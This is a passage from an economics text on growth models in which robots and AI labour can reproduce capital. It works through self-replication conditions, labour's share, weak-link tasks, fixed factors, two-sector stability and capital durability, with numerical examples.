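With A = 0.25, δ = 0.10, ρ = 0.02, η = 2 and α = 1/3, capital grows by 9.75 per cent a year, consumption and wages both grow by 3.25 per cent, and the price of a machine falls by 6.5 per cent. Over fifty years, the capital stock grows about 131-fold, consumption grows about fivefold, and the price of a machine falls to 4 per cent of its starting level.

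Growth is positive whenever A exceeds δ + ρ. The consumption sector affects only how fast growth is. If α were 2/3, capital would grow by 7.8 per cent a year and consumption by 5.2 per cent. Better baking technology or more land to bake on would raise the level of consumption but leave both growth rates unchanged. Rebelo finds that a tax on investment lowers the growth rate, as a lower A would, while a constant tax on consumption has no effect on it.

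Labour's share of income stays constant even though capital grows without limit. Trammell and Korinek put this share at 1 − α, or two thirds here, which is labour's share of the consumption sector's output. Labour's share of gross income, which includes investment, is also constant but lower, at about 30 per cent in the numerical case. In that case 79 per cent of machines make other machines, and the economy invests about 56 per cent of its gross income, far above any ordinary saving rate.

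The investment sector uses no labour, so it is as capital-intensive as it can be, but the economy does not move to complete specialisation. It keeps making bread indefinitely, because savers decide how many machines to build in response to the falling price of machines. Complete specialisation in the economy with fixed recipes required households that accepted any division of income between bread and machines.

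Trammell and Korinek set aside the constant labour share because they regard it as a special case that depends on Cobb-Douglas baking. If bakers could replace workers with capital more easily, labour's share would fall towards zero. If replacing them were harder, capital would keep growing, but consumption would approach a ceiling that only better labour-augmenting technology could raise. With an elasticity of 0.5 in baking, optimal saving implies that capital grows by 6.5 per cent a year in the long run, while consumption hardly changes.

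Growth also does not require a linear technology. Rebelo shows that a "core" of capital goods is enough, provided they can be produced with constant returns and without using any input in fixed supply, directly or indirectly. Capital goods outside the core can depend on land. The core can also contain several kinds of capital that help to produce one another, each with diminishing returns on its own, as physical capital and human skill do in one of his models.

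### Robots that make robots

Ray and Mookherjee ask when such a core exists in an economy with many industries. Their model has an unlimited number of consumption goods and three further sectors, which produce machines, robot services and education. Every sector combines machines with tasks that people or robots can do. The total supply of human labour is fixed, and technology is constant.

The self-replication condition concerns the robot sector alone. It holds if producing one unit of robot services would use up less than one unit of robot services when robots do all the tasks involved and machines are so plentiful that using them costs nothing.

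Ray and Mookherjee illustrate this with a robot sector that has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between machines and tasks. With unlimited machines, a unit of tasks yields at most 2 units of robot services. If a robot does ν times the work of a person, a unit of robot services supplies ν units of tasks, which yield at most 2ν units of robot services. Robots can therefore reproduce themselves only if ν is above one half. With an elasticity of 1 or more, the condition holds for any positive ν, because enough machines can make up for however little work a robot does.

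Self-replication puts an upper limit on the price of robots, measured in machine rentals, and this limit does not depend on human wages. If robots were very expensive compared with machines, a producer could rent a few robots, combine them with many cheap machines, and make more robot services than it rented. Competing producers would do this until the price fell to the cost of production.

The price limit then applies to every other industry, since all of them can rent the same robots, and no task can cost more than renting robots to do it. Machine-building is one of these industries, so the price of a machine is limited too, and its rental cannot fall below a certain fraction of that price. That fraction is the floor on the return to capital that sustained accumulation needs. Bakeries and other consumption industries do not have to reproduce anything, because their output does not go back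 into production.

The example's remaining sectors are Cobb-Douglas with equal shares for machines and tasks. Its equations imply the limits below.

| Work of a robot relative to a person (ν) | Highest robot price, in machine rentals | Highest wage-rental ratio | Lowest yearly return on a machine, before wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | no limit | 0 |
| 0.6 | 66 | 110 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 0.41 |
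| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The return in the last column equals √(2ν) − 1. When ν is 0.6, the return is slightly below 0.10, so robots can reproduce themselves but the return does not cover depreciation of 10 per cent. With that depreciation rate and a ρ of 0.02, sustained accumulation requires ν to be above about 0.63. When ν is one half or less, nobody makes robots, growth stops, and labour keeps half of national income.

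Once ν is high enough, the economy can keep growing even with an elasticity of 0.5 in robot-making or a Cobb-Douglas machine sector. In the earlier comparison, a shortage of workers limited growth under both technologies, but here robots can do the workers' tasks and the economy can produce more robots.

### What the theorem assumes

Ray and Mookherjee prove that income per person grows without limit if the self-replication condition holds and some households are patient enough. For those households, the lowest possible return on capital must exceed depreciation plus their impatience. If no households are this patient, savers may stop adding to capital once its return has fallen far enough, and the proof no longer applies.

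The theorem also assumes that robots could do every task, at some cost. Employing people may still be cheaper at first. As capital accumulates, human labour becomes scarcer compared with machines, and wages tend to rise relative to the capped price of robots. Every sector that keeps growing therefore approaches full automation, although it may still employ some people.

The theorem further assumes asymptotic homotheticity, which means that the fraction of spending on each good approaches a constant as people grow richer. With this assumption, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages can still rise for ever if there are jobs in which people become extremely productive relative to robots as human labour gets scarce, and if moving into those jobs does not become ever more expensive. Otherwise wages have an upper limit.

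Finally, the theorem relies on the asymmetry between capital and human labour described earlier. People can still improve their skills within one job, but each improvement costs more than the last.

Dropping these assumptions has quite different consequences:

- If self-replication fails, people remain indispensable in making robots. Higher wages then make robots dearer as well, which holds back automation. Ray and Mookherjee show that labour keeps a positive share of income if substitution between machines and tasks is also difficult in every sector.
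- If only some consumption goods need people, such as live music, income still grows without limit. The prices of those goods rise without limit too. Labour's long-run share is at most the share of spending on them, and it goes to zero if buyers turn sufficiently to cheaper goods.
- If people could improve their skills indefinitely without rising costs, human capital could keep pace with machines and labour could keep its share.
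- If richer households keep shifting their spending towards goods that firms automate last, labour can also keep a positive share. Growth does not depend on this.

Ray and Mookherjee note that if each industry needs its own kind of robot, growth requires self-replication for at least one capital good in an essential sector, along with all the robots that help to make it directly or indirectly. The result about labour's share requires self-replication for every type of robot.

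### From the most labour-intensive case to self-replication

In Phelps's two-sector economy, which he calls "Austrian", labour alone makes the capital good and the capital good makes the consumer good, so the investment sector is as labour-intensive as it could be. Suppose the capital good is an oven, each of 100 workers can build 0.25 ovens a year, and a tenth of all ovens wear out annually. Even if everyone builds ovens full time, the stock can never exceed 250.

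Now suppose the workers can also build robots that do exactly what they do, and that a robot takes as much labour as an oven and wears out as fast. A robot then builds 0.25 robots a year and loses 0.1 of itself to wear. If everyone, human and robot, builds robots, the number of robots R changes by

0.25(100 + R) − 0.1R = 25 + 0.15R

The number of robots grows from zero to about 508 after ten years and 2,561 after twenty. Without robots, the same effort would produce 163 ovens after ten years and 220 after twenty. Machine-building still uses only labour, but most of that labour now comes from robots that the sector itself produces.

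Such robots are AI labour, a stock distinct from the ovens. If they were classed as capital, the investment sector would appear to have gone from using no capital to using almost nothing else, although each job in it was the same as before. With ρ = 0.02 and η = 2, robots, ovens and consumption all eventually grow by 6.5 per cent a year.

Workers are worse off here than in the mixed economy. Before the robots, an oven has to earn 12 per cent of its price a year to cover wear and investors' impatience, and the wage settles at about 2.1 times what an oven produces. Once robots can build robots, investors can earn 25 per cent before wear, so they pay less for an oven. The wage falls 52 per cent, to exactly what one oven produces, and stays there.

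Phelps expects wages to recover, because higher profits attract investment until the ratio of capital to total labour returns to its earlier level. This holds if robots arrive once, as a wave of immigrants might, but not if investors can keep adding robots as easily as ovens, because the return on capital then never falls back to where it was. Phelps doubts that robots could multiply for ever, since they would run into limits of space and atmosphere.

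### One task that needs a person

Making machines might involve a task that only people can do, such as a final safety decision or a difficult repair. Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for the scarcity of others.

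They consider what happens if machines become infinitely good at 95 per cent of tasks while people must do the other 5 per cent. At an elasticity of 0.5, their preferred value, output rises 20-fold and then grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks. The same formula gives a factor of 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.25 and 8,000 at 0.75, so the gain is very sensitive to the elasticity, but it is finite in each case.

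Their bottleneck affects the economy's whole output, which people can consume or invest. For capital growth, only the bottleneck's place in production matters. If bread needs a human baker but machines can reproduce without people, capital keeps growing, as in the mixed economy. If every kind of machine or robot needs a human task that nothing can replace, the return in the investment sector falls towards zero and capital stops growing. An elasticity of 1 would not prevent this, since the marginal product in the Cobb-Douglas sector also falls to zero. The objection therefore holds if the core contains such a task.

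Trammell and Korinek doubt that any task will remain in that position. People have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so machines that reproduced all of them could also do any new task that people invented for themselves. Rising wages would supply the incentive. In one of their models, an owner can turn a unit of ordinary capital into a robot that does θ times a worker's labour (their θ has nothing to do with impatience). This becomes profitable once capital per worker exceeds

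α/((1 − α)θ)

If α is 1/3 and a robot does a twentieth of a worker's labour, the threshold is 10 units of capital per worker. So a task that people do today only because their labour is cheap is not a lasting obstacle to unlimited growth. This argument does not apply to tasks that people insist on reserving for themselves, for example because they want a human to be accountable for the safety of a robot factory.

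Even when complete automation arrives, the difference between it and nearly complete automation may take a long time to show. In simulations for the January 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti compare an economy that eventually automates everything with one where people always do 3 per cent of tasks. Growth explodes in the first and falls to 0.5 per cent a year in the second. Yet income per person is almost the same in both for the next 75 years. By 2060, it is 19 per cent above a path of constant growth in both.

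In a third simulation, some tasks remain human at every date, but their share shrinks towards zero and growth also explodes. So a fixed set of human tasks stops growth, but a shrinking set does not necessarily do so.

These dates are less certain than the logic behind them. The calibration relies on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks firms have automated in the past. It also assumes that machines improve at their tasks 5 percentage points a year faster than people do, whereas Jones and Tonetti put the historical gap at at least 3 points in their March 2026 version. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

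### Land, energy and minerals

Even if robots replaced every worker, production would still need materials and energy. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, add a factor in fixed supply to a model of automation and hold general productivity constant. The fixed factor earns a constant share of income. Once capital and labour are interchangeable, the return on capital keeps falling as capital accumulates, until it equals δ + ρ. Capital then stops growing, and the wage has fallen to the rental of a unit of capital. In their simulation with a fixed-factor share of 10 per cent, wages peak after about 10 years and labour loses its scarcity value after about 25.

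Machines are made with silicon, metals and electricity, so these inputs are hard to keep out of the core of capital goods that reproduces itself. If their supply is limited, they bring back the diminishing returns that self-replication was supposed to remove. Land in Rebelo's consumption sector is different because it limits the growth of bread but not of machines.

How much a fixed factor matters depends on its share. Suppose the return on capital starts at 0.25 and accumulation ends when it reaches 0.12. If the fixed factor's share is m, capital (with the interchangeable labour added in) can grow by a factor of

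(0.25/0.12)^(1/m)

A share of 30 per cent allows about 12-fold growth, 10 per cent allows about 1,500-fold, and 5 per cent allows 2.4 million-fold.

Trammell and Korinek use a land share of 5 per cent, because natural resources currently earn less than that and their share is not appreciably rising. They also let productivity grow, so long-run output growth equals productivity growth divided by the land share. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year then supports output growth of 20 per cent. Without automation, when labour is the scarce factor and capital earns a third of income, the same productivity growth supports output growth of 1.5 per cent. Scarce land therefore need not rule out very fast growth. However, this does not restore sustained accumulation in the strict sense, because the formula gives zero growth when technology is constant.

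The reply also depends on the land share staying at 5 per cent as machines multiply, which requires that firms can keep substituting machines for land and energy as easily as the Cobb-Douglas form implies. If substitution is harder, the fixed factor's share rises towards 100 per cent and output reaches a ceiling. Trammell and Korinek accept this but consider such a limit unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, partly because people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. But at 9.75 per cent a year, the rate in the mixed economy, capital grows 5,000-fold in about 87 years. If each machine still needed as much energy as it does now, machines could by then be using most of that sunlight.

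## When AI is both a product and a worker

Suppose that AI can do every job, including building machines and producing more AI, and that it becomes so plentiful that human labour is a negligible part of production. Owners then invest in two growing stocks, machines (K) and AI labour (M). In the basic model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, by contrast, people produce all the AI, and the AI works only in the final-goods sector, so a fixed workforce with constant technology can produce only a limited amount of AI a year. If AI also works in the AI-producing sector, the number of people no longer limits AI production, and both stocks can grow for ever provided that together they satisfy the self-replication condition.

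The ratio of AI to machines, M/K, now takes the place of capital per worker. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1993) show in *Transitional Dynamics in Two-Sector Models of Endogenous Growth* that when an economy has two growing stocks, its adjustment depends only on the ratio between them. An economy with twice as much of both stocks follows the same path at twice the size.

The AI-intensive sector is now the one that uses more AI per machine. Each sector's product is also an input to both sectors, so a sector can be intensive in its own product or in the other's.

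### Two pairs of recipes

The two cases below use the same two recipes but swap which product each one makes. The figures are the stocks a sector needs to produce one unit a year.

| | Machines per new machine | AI per new machine | Machines per new unit of AI | AI per new unit of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Case 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

In case 1, machine-building uses a third of a unit of AI per machine and AI production uses two units per machine, so each sector is intensive in its own product. In case 2, machine-building is the AI-intensive sector, so each sector is intensive in the other's product. In both cases, a tenth of the machines and a tenth of the AI wear out each year, and society invests all its output.

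Growth is balanced when both stocks grow at the same rate. Let m be the amount of AI per machine and G the new output of each stock as a fraction of that stock. For every existing machine, the economy then produces G machines and Gm units of AI. In case 1 this requires

1 = G(3 + m) (machines)

m = G(1 + 2m) (AI)

Dividing one equation by the other gives m² + m = 1, so m is about 0.618 and G is 1/3.618, or 27.6 per cent. After wear, both stocks grow by 17.6 per cent a year. The same steps for case 2 give 3m² = 2, so m is about 0.816, G is 29.0 per cent and growth is 19.0 per cent.

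Reassigning the recipes therefore hardly changes the growth rate. If AI and machines both wore out at 30 per cent a year, both economies would shrink. If AI wore out at 30 per cent and machines still at 10 per cent, both would grow at exactly 10 per cent. Whether growth can continue depends on how productive the two recipes are together, compared with wear. The ranking affects what happens when the mix of stocks is not quite right.

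### Case 1: a small surplus grows

Suppose first that the economy keeps both stocks fully employed whenever it can. With I_K for new machines and I_M for new AI, full employment in case 1 requires

3I_K + I_M = K

I_K + 2I_M = M

which gives I_K = (2K − M)/5 and I_M = (3M − K)/5. An extra unit of AI therefore raises AI output by 0.6 and lowers machine output by 0.2. This is the Rybczynski effect again, but now the sector that expands is the one that makes the stock already in surplus. Adding the nine tenths of each stock that survive gives

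K(t+1) = 1.3K − 0.2M

M(t+1) = 1.5M − 0.2K

For most mixes of machines and AI, a year of production changes the mix. For two special mixes, it multiplies both stocks by the same number and leaves the mix as it was. Mathematicians call such a number an eigenvalue. To find it, write λ for the number and require that K(t+1) = λK and M(t+1) = λM. Eliminating K and M leaves

(1.3 − λ)(1.5 − λ) = 0.04

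and the solutions are about 1.176 and 1.624.

The eigenvalue of 1.176 belongs to the balanced mix of 0.618 units of AI per machine, which grows by 17.6 per cent a year. The other eigenvalue, 1.624, has a mix of −1.618 units of AI per machine. The minus sign means a surplus of one stock and a shortage of the other, so no economy can consist of this mix alone. But any starting position is the sum of a balanced economy and some amount of this imbalance.

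An economy with 100 machines and 65 units of AI, for example, has about 5 per cent too much AI. Its stocks are the sum of a balanced economy of 101.4 machines and 62.7 units of AI and an imbalance of −1.4 machines and +2.3 units of AI. The balanced part grows by 17.6 per cent a year and the imbalance by 62.4 per cent. After ten years the balanced part is 515 machines and 318 units of AI, and the imbalance is −182 machines and +294 units, so the economy has 333 machines and 613 units of AI.

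| Year | Case 1: machines | AI | AI per machine | Case 2: machines | AI | AI per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 | 100 | 65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 137 | 93 | 0.68 | 128 | 103 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 184 | 136 | 0.74 | 180 | 147 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 243 | 209 | 0.86 | 255 | 208 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 303 | 342 | 1.13 | 361 | 295 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 333 | 613 | 1.84 | 511 | 417 | 0.82 |
| 11 | 310 | 852 | 2.75 | 608 | 496 | 0.82 |

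Machine-building stops in year 11, when the economy's ratio of AI to machines exceeds the two to one that AI production uses. If the economy keeps using as much of both stocks as it can, it produces only AI from then on. The stock of machines shrinks by a tenth a year as they wear out, and AI output falls at the same rate because each unit of AI takes a machine to produce. The economy ends up shrinking, although it could have grown by 17.6 per cent a year for ever. If it starts with 60 units of AI instead of 65, the opposite happens and AI production stops in year 9.

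### Case 2: a surplus corrects itself

In case 2, an extra unit of AI raises machine output by 0.6 and lowers AI output by 0.2, because machine-building is now the AI-intensive sector. The economy uses the surplus of AI to make the machines it lacks. The stocks follow

K(t+1) = 0.7K + 0.6M

M(t+1) = 0.4K + 0.7M

and the condition for the eigenvalues is (0.7 − λ)² = 0.24, which gives 1.190 and 0.210. The balanced part grows by 19 per cent a year, while the imbalance shrinks to about a fifth of its size. From the same start of 100 machines and 65 units of AI, which is some 20 per cent too little AI for this technology, the mix is within 1 per cent of balance after two years.

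The ranking that causes problems in case 1 also appears in Uzawa's original result, where a capital-intensive investment sector could make the economy unstable. Uzawa's model had only one stock that could grow, but Bond and colleagues point out in a 1993 working paper on two growing stocks that the situations are analogous. In both, the sector that makes a stock also uses it intensively.

### Idle capacity and consumption as steering

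The collapse in case 1 comes from the rule that every machine and every unit of AI must work whenever possible. A planner who cared about long-run growth would break this rule in the first year. With 100 machines and 65 units of AI, the planner could build 28.4 machines and 14.7 units of AI, instead of 27 and 19. This uses all the machines but leaves about 7 units of AI idle. The next year starts with the balanced mix of 118.4 machines and 73.2 units of AI, and both can be fully used from then on. At balanced-growth prices, the correction leaves the combined stock worth about 0.7 per cent less than it would be under the full-use rule.

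Consumption can also keep the stocks of machines and AI growing at the same rate, without leaving anything idle. Suppose people can either consume the machine sector's output or install it, like Solow's corn. An economy in case 1 with 100 machines and 50 units of AI makes 30 units of this good and 10 of AI. If people consume 10 units of the good and install 20, both stocks grow by 10 per cent.

If the economy starts with 51 units of AI and people still eat 10, AI per machine goes from 2 per cent too high to 2.9 per cent too high within a year. If they eat 6.8 instead, the extra machines restore the balance in that time. With 49 units of AI, they would have to eat 13.2 to do the same. Most people would prefer to spread such a change over several years, which is possible as long as they correct the imbalance faster than it grows.

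### Making only the scarce stock

When the starting mix is far from balance, small corrections are not enough. Suppose a case 1 economy begins with 100 machines and 250 units of AI and invests all its output. It cannot fully use both stocks. It employs the most AI by producing only AI, even though AI is already in surplus. After five years under this policy, it has 59 machines and 476 units of AI.

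The planner instead builds only machines. In the first year, all 100 machines work with 33 units of AI to make 33 new machines, and the other 217 units of AI stand idle. The stock of machines grows by 23 per cent a year, while AI wears out and is not replaced. After four years there are 231 machines and 164 units of AI. In the fifth year the planner resumes AI production on a small scale, and the economy reaches the balanced mix with 277 machines and 171 units of AI.

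This specialisation is complete but temporary, and it removes the imbalance that caused it. The runaway economies with fixed labour, by contrast, ended up specialised.

In case 2 the same phase is shorter and does not require a planner. When the economy starts with 100 machines and 250 units of AI, building only machines is also the policy that employs the most AI. A year later the economy has 190 machines and 225 units of AI, and both sectors operate.

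Bond and colleagues describe this temporary specialisation in an economy like case 2, but where firms can substitute between the two stocks. If one stock is too plentiful for both sectors to operate at the usual prices, its rental falls until the sector making the scarce stock uses all of the plentiful one. The other sector reopens once the ratio of the two stocks returns to the range of diversification. With fixed recipes, the rental of the surplus stock falls to zero and part of it stands idle.

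### What prices do in the two cases

A market has no planner, so investors must decide which stock to build by comparing returns. Let q be the price of a unit of AI in machines, and let r_K and r_M be the yearly rentals of a machine and a unit of AI, also in machines. In case 1, competition makes each price equal to cost:

3r_K + r_M = 1 (a machine)

r_K + 2r_M = q (a unit of AI)

An investor who buys a machine this year has its rental and nine tenths of a machine next year. One who spends the same on AI has 1/q units of it, with their rental and their resale value. Investors hold both stocks only if the two choices pay equally. Writing next year's values with a prime, this means

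r_K′ + 0.9 = (r_M′ + 0.9q′)/q

The price stays constant if q is 0.618. The return is then 17.6 per cent after wear, the same as the growth rate of an economy that invests everything. (That q equals the balanced m in case 1 is a coincidence of these recipes.)

If the price of AI is 5 per cent too high in case 1, it is 3.6 per cent too high a year later and 2.6 per cent too high the year after. AI production is AI-intensive, so by the Stolper-Samuelson result a high price of AI raises the rental of AI by an even larger percentage and lowers the rental of machines. AI then earns more than machines, and investors hold machines only because they expect AI to lose value. The price of AI therefore falls back.

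In case 2 the constant price is about 1.22. Suppose AI sells for 1.25, about 2 per cent above that. AI production is now machine-intensive, so the high price of AI raises the rental of machines and lowers the rental of AI. Investors then hold AI only if they expect its price to rise further. The price must reach 1.375 after one year and 2.42 after two. After that, no price for the following year can satisfy investors while both sectors operate.

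So in case 1 prices return to balance while quantities drift away from it. Each year a small price error shrinks by a factor of 1.38, and the imbalance in quantities, relative to the size of the economy, grows by the same factor. The reverse happens in case 2, where the imbalance shrinks and a small price error grows, both by a factor of 5.7 a year.

Dale Jorgenson proved the general result for Wassily Leontief's 1953 dynamic input-output model, of which the two cases are small examples. Jorgenson (1960), in *A dual stability theorem*, shows that if outputs in a closed economy of this kind are stable, prices must be unstable, and the reverse. A companion article, *Growth and Fluctuations* (Jorgenson, 1960), weakens the reverse: unstable outputs may go with unstable prices too. Jorgenson thought that both were unstable in all the models economists had by then estimated from data. *On the complete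 instability of empirically implemented dynamic Leontief models* likewise reports that every forward-looking model investigated was unstable, although theorists had expected stability. Backward-looking versions appeared exceptionally stable, so the instability depends on how investment responds to future output as well as on the recipes.

Jorgenson concluded that the model was incomplete. One way to complete it is to drop the assumption that firms always use all their capital. Solow (1959) did this in *Competitive valuation in a dynamic input-output system*, and also let people expect prices to change. Zaghini (1971), in *Solow Prices and the Dual Stability Paradox in the Leontief Dynamic System*, traced the paradox to an inconsistency in the assumption of correct expectations, on which Solow's prices rest.

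Another approach is to assume that accumulation is planned with foresight, which removes the unstable paths. In case 2, nobody who can work out where a price of 1.25 leads will pay it, so the price has to start at 1.22. In case 1, people who foresee a shortage of machines adjust their consumption early enough to prevent it. Jorgenson accepted this approach for development planning, but in 1960 he saw no evidence that it explained how actual economies behave. He preferred a rule in which firms with too much of a stock cut their investment in proportion to the excess. This rule requires firms to know only their own stocks.

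Foresight is therefore reassuring only to the extent that it is accurate. If investors merely extrapolate, the likely danger in case 1 is overbuilding the stock that is already plentiful, and in case 2 it is a speculative rise in the price of one stock.

### What factor intensity does and does not change

Bond, Wang and Yip (1996) worked out the case with full foresight in *A general two-sector model of endogenous growth with human and physical capital*. Their two stocks are physical capital and human capital, meaning the skill people acquire through education. A goods sector makes output that people can consume or add to physical capital, and an education sector makes human capital. Both sectors use both stocks under constant returns to scale, and firms can substitute one stock for the other.

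Bond and colleagues prove that this economy has exactly one balanced growth path and that the path is saddle-path stable under either factor-intensity ranking. This means that for each starting mix near balance, one choice of consumption and prices leads to the balanced path, and people with foresight make that choice. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin had reached the same conclusion about stability in their 1992 working paper, which Bond and colleagues describe as based on calibrated Cobb-Douglas models. The later proof does not depend on that functional form.

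In an economy like case 1, prices matter more when inputs can be substituted than when recipes are fixed. As physical capital becomes more plentiful relative to skill, the price of skill rises, which draws resources into education. At fixed prices, the same accumulation would have shrunk the education sector and worsened the imbalance. In an economy like case 2, the price of skill jumps to its long-run level and stays there while quantities adjust.

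If physical capital is scarce at the start, it grows faster than human capital under both rankings, but the ranking also affects the return on capital and the growth of consumption on the path to balance. In an economy like case 2, the return is constant, so consumption grows at its long-run rate from the beginning. In an economy like case 1, the return starts high and falls, and consumption grows faster than its long-run rate for a time.

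Greater patience also shifts the mix of AI and machines in opposite directions under the two rankings, although in both it raises the long-run growth rate and leaves the long-run relative price of the two stocks unchanged. If people in case 1 consume enough of the machine sector's output to slow growth from 17.6 to 10 per cent, the balanced amount of AI per machine falls from 0.62 to 0.5. In case 2, slowing growth from 19 to 10 per cent raises that amount from 0.82 to 1. Because nobody consumes AI, slower growth means producing less AI relative to its stock, which requires holding less of whichever stock AI production uses intensively.

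Bond and colleagues find that factor taxes can make the balanced path unstable if they drive a large wedge between the two sectors. Such taxes can also make many paths lead to it, in which case technology and preferences no longer determine which path the economy takes. The group's 1993 working paper suggests why. With taxes, the price of human capital depends on how the sectors rank by what they pay for each factor, while output still depends on how they rank by physical quantities. Without taxes the two rankings are the same, and either prices or quantities are stable, but not both. If taxes make the rankings differ, prices and quantities can both be stable or both be unstable.

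### Reading human capital as AI labour

In Bond and colleagues' model, human capital behaves much as AI labour does here. They assume that more skill per worker is a perfect substitute for more workers, and that education uses libraries and laboratories as well as teachers. Replacing skill with AI, and education with AI production, leaves their mathematics unchanged.

An older and simpler model lets human capital produce itself without any machines. Lucas (1988), in *On the mechanics of economic development*, adapted it from a 1965 paper by Uzawa, and economists now call it the Uzawa-Lucas model. If h is a worker's skill, u the fraction of time spent producing goods, and B the effectiveness of learning, then

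growth rate of h = B(1 − u)

Goods production uses skill and physical capital, but learning uses only skill and time. Education therefore uses its own product as intensively as possible, which makes this an extreme form of case 1. Skill grows at a rate of (B − ρ)/η if the population is constant and there are none of the spillovers between workers that Lucas also considers. If B is 5 per cent, ρ is 2 per cent and η is 2, skill grows by 1.5 per cent a year and people spend 30 per cent of their time learning. The goods sector's technology does not affect this growth rate.

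The same rule applies to the robots that built robots in Phelps's economy. When wear is included, the formula gives their growth rate of 6.5 per cent.

Continued growth in skill in the Uzawa-Lucas model depends on the assumption that a given share of time always raises skill by the same percentage, however skilled people already are. If each further percentage increase took more effort, growth in skill would fade to zero no matter how long people studied. People learn quickly when young and then more slowly, which looks like diminishing returns, but Lucas offers another explanation, that skill acquired late in life has fewer years in which to pay off. He also cites work by Sherwin Rosen showing that the assumption fits data on individual earnings. Ray and Mookherjee's model makes the opposite assumption.

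Finite lifespans also make human capital harder to accumulate. If people passed none of their skill on, a family's stock of skill would not grow from one generation to the next, however much each member learned. Lucas therefore has to assume that children start with skill proportional to what their elders have reached, and he calls the accumulation of human capital "a social activity" with no counterpart in physical capital.

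AI labour avoids much of this. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* contrasts artificial agents, which owners can run on any available computing resources, with human knowledge and time, which are tied to individual workers. A new copy of an AI system doesn't have to start from childhood, and it doesn't need a fixed amount of human time to be useful. For AI, constant returns mean only that doubling both machines and AI doubles the production of new AI, which is a more ordinary assumption than unlimited human learning.

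However, the assumption of constant returns is safer for the quantity of AI than for its quality. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* combines the two in one measure of effective capacity, as Lucas does when he treats one worker with twice the skill as equal to two workers. Making more copies of an existing system may follow constant returns, while making each copy better may become steadily harder. Even then, M can grow through copying, as long as machines and AI can together reproduce the existing kind of AI faster than it wears out.

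Ownership also limits the comparison. Bond and colleagues assume a representative household that owns both stocks and chooses how much of each to build. Unlike a person's skill, AI labour can be sold as an asset or held by an owner who does none of its work. The results on growth and stability carry over to AI if its owners save and plan as that household does.

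## Capital that is used up and capital that lasts

In most of the numerical cases so far, a tenth of the capital stock wears out each year. Some capital is used up much faster. A bakery uses up its flour and fuel in one batch, but its oven lasts for years. Economists call the flour and fuel circulating capital and the oven fixed capital. In the models, the depreciation rate δ is 1 for circulating capital, because none of this period's stock survives into the next, and below 1 for fixed capital.

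### Replacing the whole stock every period

Let s be the share of capital that makes new capital, and A the number of units that one unit makes in a period. Adding what survives, the stock multiplies each period by

sA + 1 − δ

With a yearly A of 0.25 and a δ of 0.1, the capital stock can grow by up to 15 per cent a year, and it stays constant if 40 per cent of it is used to make new capital. If δ is 1 instead, the stock falls to a quarter of its size within a year, even if all of it is used to make new capital.

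A unit of capital lasts 1/δ periods on average, so it can make A/δ units over its life. Growth requires A/δ to be above 1. If A is 0.25, a machine with a δ of 0.1 lasts ten periods on average and makes 2.5 others, while one with a δ of 1 lasts a single period and makes a quarter of another. If savers are impatient, the earlier requirement that A exceed δ + ρ becomes A > 1 + ρ for circulating capital.

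The speed of growth depends on how soon capital produces its output, not just on how much it produces over its life. Circulating capital with a yearly A of 2.5 makes 2.5 units over its life, the same as the durable capital, but its stock can multiply by 2.5 a year instead of 1.15 because the output arrives sooner.

An economy can therefore reproduce itself without lasting capital if its production methods are productive enough. Steedman's *Robots and Capitalism* gives an example in which production uses up the software and hardware in every cycle. One unit of each makes 5 units of software, and 3 units of software with 5 of hardware make 8 of hardware. If making the software also takes a unit of labour, at a wage of half a unit of the consumption good, the profit rate is 13.31 per cent a cycle. If it takes no labour, the profit rate is 31.73 per cent, and both stocks could grow at that rate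 if owners reinvested all their profits. Steedman was answering Tessa Morris-Suzuki, who had argued from Marx's theory of surplus value that full automation would leave no profits.

Most industries use both kinds of capital, so A must be net of materials and power. Suppose a machine helps to make one new machine's worth of goods a year, and production uses up materials and power worth 0.75 of a machine. The A that matters for growth is then 0.25. If production used up 0.9, the remaining 0.1 would be just enough to replace worn-out machines. If it used up everything, the number of machines could not grow even if they never wore out.

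*The AI industrial explosion part 2* applies this accounting to 71 sectors of the US economy, assuming that robots and AI do all the work with today's techniques. In its model, only the output left after materials, wear and consumption can go into new capital. The fastest possible growth rate is 0.53 a year (doubling in about 1.3 years) if firms use their capital as they do now, and 0.71 a year (doubling in just under one year) if it runs day and night. Longer hours raise a machine's yearly output, but not the output from a tonne of ore or a kilowatt-hour.

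### How long is a period?

The implications of a δ of 1 depend on the length of the period. If inputs return 1.05 times themselves each month, A is barely above the minimum, but the stock grows by about 80 per cent a year. Steedman does not say how long a cycle takes. His automated economy could grow 27-fold in a year if a cycle took a month, but growth would be 5.7 per cent a year if it took five years.

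For fixed capital, the choice of period matters much less. A machine that makes 0.25 machines a year and depreciates by 10% a year makes about 0.02 machines a month and depreciates by about 0.8% a month, so the model gives nearly the same growth with either period. For circulating capital, the period has to be the time between putting an input into production and having the output ready to use.

Fixed capital also has such a delay, since a factory takes time to build. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, output of electricity and other utilities takes 2.4 years to double if all capital runs day and night and new capital starts working immediately. An average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years lengthens the doubling time to about 4 years.

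### What it costs to hire a robot

Durability also affects when a robot replaces a worker. Suppose a robot costs c units of the consumption good and does the work of one person. An investor who buys one and rents it out has to recover the interest r on the purchase price and whatever value the robot loses during the period. The rent, known as the user cost of capital, is therefore

c(1 + r) if the robot lasts one period

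c(r + δ) if it lasts longer

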